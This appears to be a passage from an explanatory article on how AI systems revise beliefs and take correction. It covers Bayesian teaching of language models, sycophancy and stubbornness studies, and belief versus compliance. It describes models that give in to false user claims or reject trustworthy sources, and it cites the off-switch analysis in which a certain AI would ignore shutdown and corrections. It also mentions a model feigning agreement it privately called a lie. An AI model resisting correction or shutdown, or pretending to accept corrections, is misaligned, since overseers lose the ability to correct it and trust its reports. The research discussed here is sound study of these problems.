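An inspector can test an AI against a formal standard without understanding its internal workings, for example by checking whether it responds the same way to two logically equivalent reports. A standard of revising as people do is much harder to test, because the share of people who revised the rule varied enormously between studies. Belief bases also exclude some known human errors, such as still blaming the paint and gas after learning that the closet was empty.

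Neither the AGM postulates nor belief bases settle whether to give up the rule or the fact, and an agent that obeys preservation may still expect a parcel on time after seeing the snow. Bayes' rule, by contrast, allows only one correct answer once an agent has a starting probability for each possibility and knows how likely the evidence would be under each. Theodore Papamarkou and colleagues argue in a position paper that the software coordinating AI agents should be consistent with Bayes' rule. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, expect that in most applications AI assistants should follow such standards rather than reproduce people's departures from them.

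Exact Bayesian calculation is practical only for small problems, and somebody has to supply the probabilities. Qiu, Sha and their co-authors, mostly at Google, tried to avoid these difficulties by training language models to imitate a Bayesian reasoner on a small problem. They then tested the models on other problems.

### Bayesian teaching

In a small flight-recommendation problem, an assistant saw three flights in each of five rounds. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant recommended one, then learned which one the user preferred. The user was a simple program. For each feature, it had a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference, which gave 624 possible users.

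The Bayesian Assistant, an ordinary program, started by treating all 624 as equally likely and updated their probabilities by Bayes' rule after every choice.

After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistants on 100 new sets of flights, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. The Bayesian Assistant was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. People who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users improved from 39% to 47%. Most language models improved little after the first round, although the best of them, Llama 3 70B, went from 45% to 58%. Asking models to reason step by step didn't meaningfully improve their results.

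Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models in two ways. In oracle teaching, the models learned from an assistant that always made the right recommendation. In Bayesian teaching, they learned from the Bayesian Assistant, including its wrong guesses. The table shows accuracy after five rounds for flights and for two tasks the models had not trained on.

| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
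|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| | Oracle | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| | Bayesian | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| | Oracle | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| | Bayesian | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| | Oracle | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| | Bayesian | 68% | 59% | 69% |

The Bayesian Assistant, though imperfect, was a better teacher than the oracle in every case. Its example shows how a guess should depend on the evidence, whereas an oracle recommends the right flight in the first round, when nothing the model has seen could justify it. After Bayesian teaching, the models made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant about 80% of the time.

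The web shopping result matters most because it involved real product descriptions and too many possible preferences for an exact Bayesian calculation. But the task was still to infer someone's tastes from repeated choices. In Park and colleagues' study of withdrawn evidence, training on one task helped little on tasks with a different structure.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on choices made by 500 real people. The untrained models started well, probably because they tend to assume that everyone wants the cheapest option, as *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) explains. Unlike the trained models, they didn't improve with more rounds. All the assistants found real people harder to predict than simulated users, since people's choices didn't always match their stated preferences. The models trained with Bayesian teaching even beat the Bayesian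 Assistant, which assumed that people chose consistently.

These experiments are good evidence that models can learn to weigh information as it accumulates, and that copying people would have been a worse plan, since the people who played the assistant were right less than half the time. The experiments didn't test how models handle contradictions, because the simulated users never changed their preferences or took anything back, so no model had to give up a belief it had been told was true. The trained models were also small and dated from 2024, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models, or models that already reason in words, would benefit from such training.

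### Taking correction from people

Suppose an AI in a pharmacy believes that the highest safe daily dose of a drug is 40 mg, and someone tells it the limit is 20 mg. If the AI follows the success postulate, it now believes 20 mg. If the next person says 80 mg, it believes that instead. This makes the AI easy to correct but also easy to mislead.

Credibility limits create the opposite risk, that an AI will reject true corrections. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, built a program around a small language model to store the model's beliefs and decide when to accept a correction. The program accepts one if its confidence in the old belief is below 0.75 or if its document store supports the correction. In tests, it accepted only 44% of true corrections to beliefs it held, along with 15% of false ones. Part of the problem was measuring confidence. One of the two measures, based on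 the probabilities the model gave to its own words, was worse than chance at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

A Bayesian AI treats the correction as evidence instead of applying a fixed threshold. Suppose it is 90% sure the dose is 40 mg, and a pharmacist is thirty times as likely to object if that figure is wrong as if it is right. If the pharmacist objects, the AI's confidence falls to 23%. If the objection comes from a stranger who is only twice as likely to object when the figure is wrong, its confidence falls to 82%. But if the AI had started out 99.99% sure, it would still be 99.7% sure after the pharmacist's objection. Weighing credibility works least well when the AI is both wrong and nearly certain, which is when people most need to correct it.

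Current language models have no such rule, but training them to resist pressure can cause a similar problem. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep a correct answer when a user merely insisted the answer was wrong. On a set of fact-checking questions, the model gave in 32.9 percentage points less often. It also became 49 to 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when it received real evidence.

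This training doesn't always make a model worse at using evidence. On questions about obscure people and works, it made the model slightly better at this and reduced giving way by 41.9 points. When Ma and colleagues trained the model on both skills together, the loss on the fact-checking questions disappeared, and the model still gave way 26.4 points less often. All four models they studied also used evidence less when it appeared as the user's own claim than when it appeared as a reference note. That is sensible if users are often wrong, but a user with good evidence will find it somewhat harder to correct the model.

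Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found a similar pattern in stronger models (*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*). On factual questions, they suggested answers that contradicted the model's own, and half of the suggestions were right.

| Who suggested the answer | Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it | Claude Opus 5 adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 78% | 21% |
| A source described as trustworthy | 98% | 27% |

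Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected nearly three quarters of the suggestions from trustworthy sources. It distinguished between the two kinds of source less than Sonnet 5 did, which looks more like stubbornness than good judgement. When Shapira and colleagues instructed models not to defer to users, the models also became less willing to follow reliable sources, even though the instructions mentioned only users.

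### Believing a correction and complying with it

The pharmacist wants the AI to stop printing "40 mg" on labels, and the AI can do so without agreeing that 40 mg is wrong. It can correctly believe that she told it to use 20 mg, print 20 mg, and report that its own evidence still favours 40 mg. Credibility limits are then much less dangerous, because the AI can reject her claim and still follow her instruction.

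An AI that isn't convinced by a correction will comply only if it has some other reason to. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed an "off-switch game", in which a robot decides whether to let a person switch it off. A robot that is unsure what the person wants has a reason to allow it, because her decision to switch it off is evidence that the robot is doing something wrong. A robot that is certain what she wants has no such reason. If an AI complies only because it treats people's instructions as evidence of what they want, it will ignore both instructions and corrections once it is certain.

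An AI can also appear to accept a correction without accepting it, like the model that agreed about stoplights after describing agreement as a lie. Shapira and colleagues tested whether models that give way to users are usually only pretending to agree. They told the models that only accuracy counted, and that either the user or only a private grader would see the answer. A user's false claim changed the answers by about the same amount either way. In these single exchanges, the models don't seem to have been agreeing just to please the user. Long arguments like those about stoplights may work differently.

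A person overseeing an AI has to know whether it believes a correction or has only complied with it. If it believes the correction, it should give the new answer to everyone. If it has only complied, the old belief may still guide its decisions in cases the instruction didn't mention, such as the dose of a related drug.

### Formal limits with readable reasons

An AI could use formal constraints to decide what to believe, then explain the change in terms people can follow. Bhambri and colleagues recommend a similar separation, in which a model's reasoning is chosen for performance and users get separate explanations. DeepSeek R1's reasoning produced the best results in three of the four models they trained, but people found it the hardest to read.

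Qiu and colleagues tried a version of this division. They had the user ask a model to rate from 1 to 5 how much it thought the user cared about things such as price, and a conventional program then used the ratings to choose a flight. This generally worked better than asking the model for a recommendation, and the user could also read and correct the model's beliefs.

Cochinescu's program applies the idea to revision. It outputs "I was wrong about X" only when its log contains a matching change of belief, but this doesn't guarantee that the new belief is true. The program also doesn't tell the user when it rejects a correction, so the user could wrongly assume that it accepted the correction.

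In Vasileiou and Yeoh's operator, by contrast, the explanation largely determines which beliefs are given up. This is risky if the AI makes up its own explanations, because people readily think of antidotes that nobody has mentioned, and a language model trained on what people write may do the same. It would be safer for the AI to weigh explanations by probability, as a Bayesian would, and give up the rule only if it is the most likely source of the error.

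Keswani and colleagues would object to an explanation composed afterwards to sound human, because they want explanations to describe the reasoning the AI used. Palod and colleagues found that one-sided arguments made people accept more wrong answers. An explanation could address both concerns by reporting what the AI recorded when it changed its mind, including the best reason to think the change was a mistake. In the case of the sugary drink, the AI might tell you that it no longer expects sugar to give you energy, that it is 70% sure the rule was wrong, and that the most likely alternative is a wrong label, which you could check.
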